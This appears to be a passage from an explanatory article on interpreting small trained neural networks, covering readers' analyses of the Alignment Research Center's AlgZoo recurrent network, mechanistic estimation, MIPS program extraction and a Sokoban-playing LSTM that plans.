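Splitting contributed little to the two successes. In the smallest network, each unit depends on the other, and the researchers explained the loop as a whole. In the largest, they found a cascade but could not use it to estimate the network's accuracy. They expect a solution would have to combine the two approaches, with an algorithm carrying out most of the analysis.

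### Readers' analyses on LessWrong

Two readers took up the challenge and posted informal reports of work in progress as comments on *AlgZoo* on the forum LessWrong. The first reader studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far predicts their recurrent input with an R² of 0.992. The coefficients depend on how long ago the largest number arrived. This fits the formulas above, since neuron 6 ignores one position and therefore responds to the second-largest number only if the largest is at that position. The reader had not yet fully worked out how the network's weights produce this behaviour, or how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

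The other reader, Keane, ablated neurons and found that almost every ablation greatly reduced accuracy. This is compatible with a cascade, because removing an early part damages everything that depends on it. But it rules out a simple division into a few essential neurons and many spare ones.

Keane also set every input to zero except the two largest, which raised accuracy to 100 per cent and made the dynamics easier to follow. On these simplified lists, the hidden state moves along a spiral, and the output matrix converts its angle into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter the size, encodes whether the largest or the second-largest number came first. Both signals lie in the same few directions of the hidden state, so an analyst could not separate them by grouping neurons.

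To analyse the spiral, Keane recorded which neurons were active at each step. With that pattern fixed, a ReLU network is linear, so one can multiply the matrices for successive steps into a single matrix and calculate its eigenvalues. This matrix depends on where the two numbers occur, so ten positions give up to 90 different matrices. The largest eigenvalue had a magnitude between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number came first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when the second-largest came first. The same recurrent weights therefore produce quite different linear networks for the two orders, and no single list of recurrence features describes both.

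The network is always right on the simplified lists, where the other eight numbers are zero, so its 4.7 per cent error rate on ordinary lists must come from those numbers. In the comments on *AlgZoo*, the Center asked whether Keane could turn the argument into an estimate of accuracy, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then posted the eigenvalue analysis, but no such estimate.

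### Progress since the challenge

No published method appears to have met the challenge for the 432-parameter network. The closest progress is on untrained networks. In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a way to estimate the average output of feedforward networks with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. However, it assumes that activity is close to normally distributed and tracks only the simplest departures from this. Training can make other departures important, and the Center has not yet extended the method to trained networks.

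This work rests on a conjecture that an estimate based on structure can always do at least as well as sampling, if the algorithm receives suitable advice about the network. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that a stronger version, which held that such an estimate could always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor, is false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, although Hilton and colleagues achieved the speed-up in several special cases. The original conjecture remains open, so there is no guarantee that the challenge has a solution.

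### Turning a network into a program

An earlier project had automated the whole process for simpler tasks. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS, a method that trains a recurrent network on a task and then converts it into a short Python program. MIPS first searches for a very small network that performs the task perfectly on test data. It then simplifies the weights in five steps:

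1. It rescales the hidden state so that its activity varies equally in all directions, which makes the next step numerically more stable.
2. It changes coordinates to put the recurrent matrix into Jordan form.
3. It uses the freedom that remains within each Jordan block to simplify the input weights.
4. It removes unnecessary constants.
5. It rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

The first three steps rely on the exact coordinate changes for linear networks, so they work only when the update is linear apart from a constant. In that case they can greatly simplify the program MIPS produces. For a network that had learned to add up the last five numbers, MIPS without these steps produced a program whose five variables depended on one another through constants such as 190 and −187. With them, the first variable stored the latest number, each of the others copied its neighbour's previous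 value, and the output was their sum. This arrangement is a delay line, and to find one in trained weights, MIPS presumably has to treat nearly equal eigenvalues as equal.

The next stage turns the hidden state into a finite-state machine. MIPS records the hidden states that occur during the task and groups them into clusters. If the clusters lie on a regular grid, each one represents a list of whole numbers. For instance, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they represent 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the number of clusters is a power of two, they may represent bits, and MIPS tries every way of assigning bits to clusters. It then looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce the transitions between states.

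For adding two binary numbers, Michaud and colleagues found four clusters, which represented an output bit and a carry bit. The resulting program is

carry ← 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

output ← carry XOR c XOR d

Both lines use the old value of the carry. Here c and d are the next digits, and XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is another cascade, because the new carry depends only on the old carry and the digits, and the output depends on the carry but never influences it. The two bits need not correspond to separate units or to perpendicular directions in the hidden state, since MIPS defines them by clusters of whole states. Michaud and colleagues also used a program-checking tool to prove that the extracted program adds binary numbers of any length correctly. The proof covers the program, so it guarantees the network's behaviour only where the two agree.

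MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, did not. At least 15 of the 32 require only sums, differences or copies of past inputs, which a linear network can compute. MIPS failed on the running maximum, the function of neurons 2 and 4 in the Center's network. More generally, it failed when noise or nonlinearity blurred the grid of states, or when the network stored information as a continuous quantity, as in tasks that ask which number has appeared most often. The benchmark also included only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly. MIPS's success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on networks that make mistakes or process continuous inputs, such as the Center's.

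### A network that plans

Much larger networks can be easier to interpret in some respects if their design already separates information. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a recurrent network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The network has three layers of LSTM units arranged to match the board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. A small set of weights, called a kernel, links one channel to another and is the same at every square. These links reach only neighbouring squares, though the network also uses a summary of the whole board. The network is not dense in the sense used here, because its design sets most connections between distant squares to zero.

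Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels. They found 20 that each represent a box's future path in one direction, and 10 that do the same for the player. A channel for boxes moving right, for example, is active at squares from which a box will later move right. Another 29 channels combine several directions, and all 59 of these are called "path channels". The other labelled channels represent the next move or the positions of objects, and 21 have no clear label.

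The kernels show how the network builds a plan. Suppose a box is at square 1 of a corridor and its target is at square 5. The network can mark "right" near the box and near the target, then extend both marks along the corridor until they meet. One kind of kernel continues a path in the same direction, and another lets it turn. Negative signals stop the path at walls and targets, and can also travel back along a dead-end path and remove it. When two directions compete at the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

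Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account in several ways:

- **Changing a plan.** They altered channels to make the player take a different move. This worked in 86.3 per cent of cases for the box channels and 53.2 per cent for the player's. The lower figure is partly due to including moments when the player was pushing a box, when the player's channels have no effect.
- **Removing memory.** They replaced the long-term state of all 59 path channels with values calculated from the previous image alone, which reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. For a random 37 of the path channels, the reduction was 41.3 per cent, so the difference was not simply due to the number of channels.
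- **Cutting links.** They set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero in a puzzle with two equally good routes. Both routes then stayed active, whereas the intact network had chosen one.

The second test is the strongest evidence of a division because it compares equal numbers of channels. It shows that most of the long-term memory lies in the path channels, but it does not show that either group works independently. The 10.5 per cent drop suggests that the other channels also carry some useful memory. The unlabelled channels sometimes matter too, apparently more on difficult puzzles.

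The path channels also differ from the Center's cascade in that they suppress one another and the last layer feeds back into the first. An analyst could not predict the network's route by running the "right" channel alone, because the route depends on competition with the channels for the other directions. The labels describe how interacting parts work together.

### From one network to others

A case study can prove that a split exists in one network, but it cannot show how common such splits are. The Center's cascade might be a typical solution to the task or an accident of one training run. The researchers did not choose the network at random, and work on networks that are hard to explain is less likely to be published. MIPS covers many tasks, but it measures how often a program can reproduce a network's behaviour, not how often networks have separate parts.

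The Alignment Research Center has released five more networks with the same 16-unit design, trained from different random starts. An analyst could rescale their neurons and search the 120 possible pairs in each network for one that tracks the running maximum and receives almost nothing from the other neurons. The cascade is probably a regular result of training on this task if all five networks have such a pair, and a peculiarity of the network already studied if none do. Tests with other list lengths and network sizes would then show whether the result extends beyond this design.
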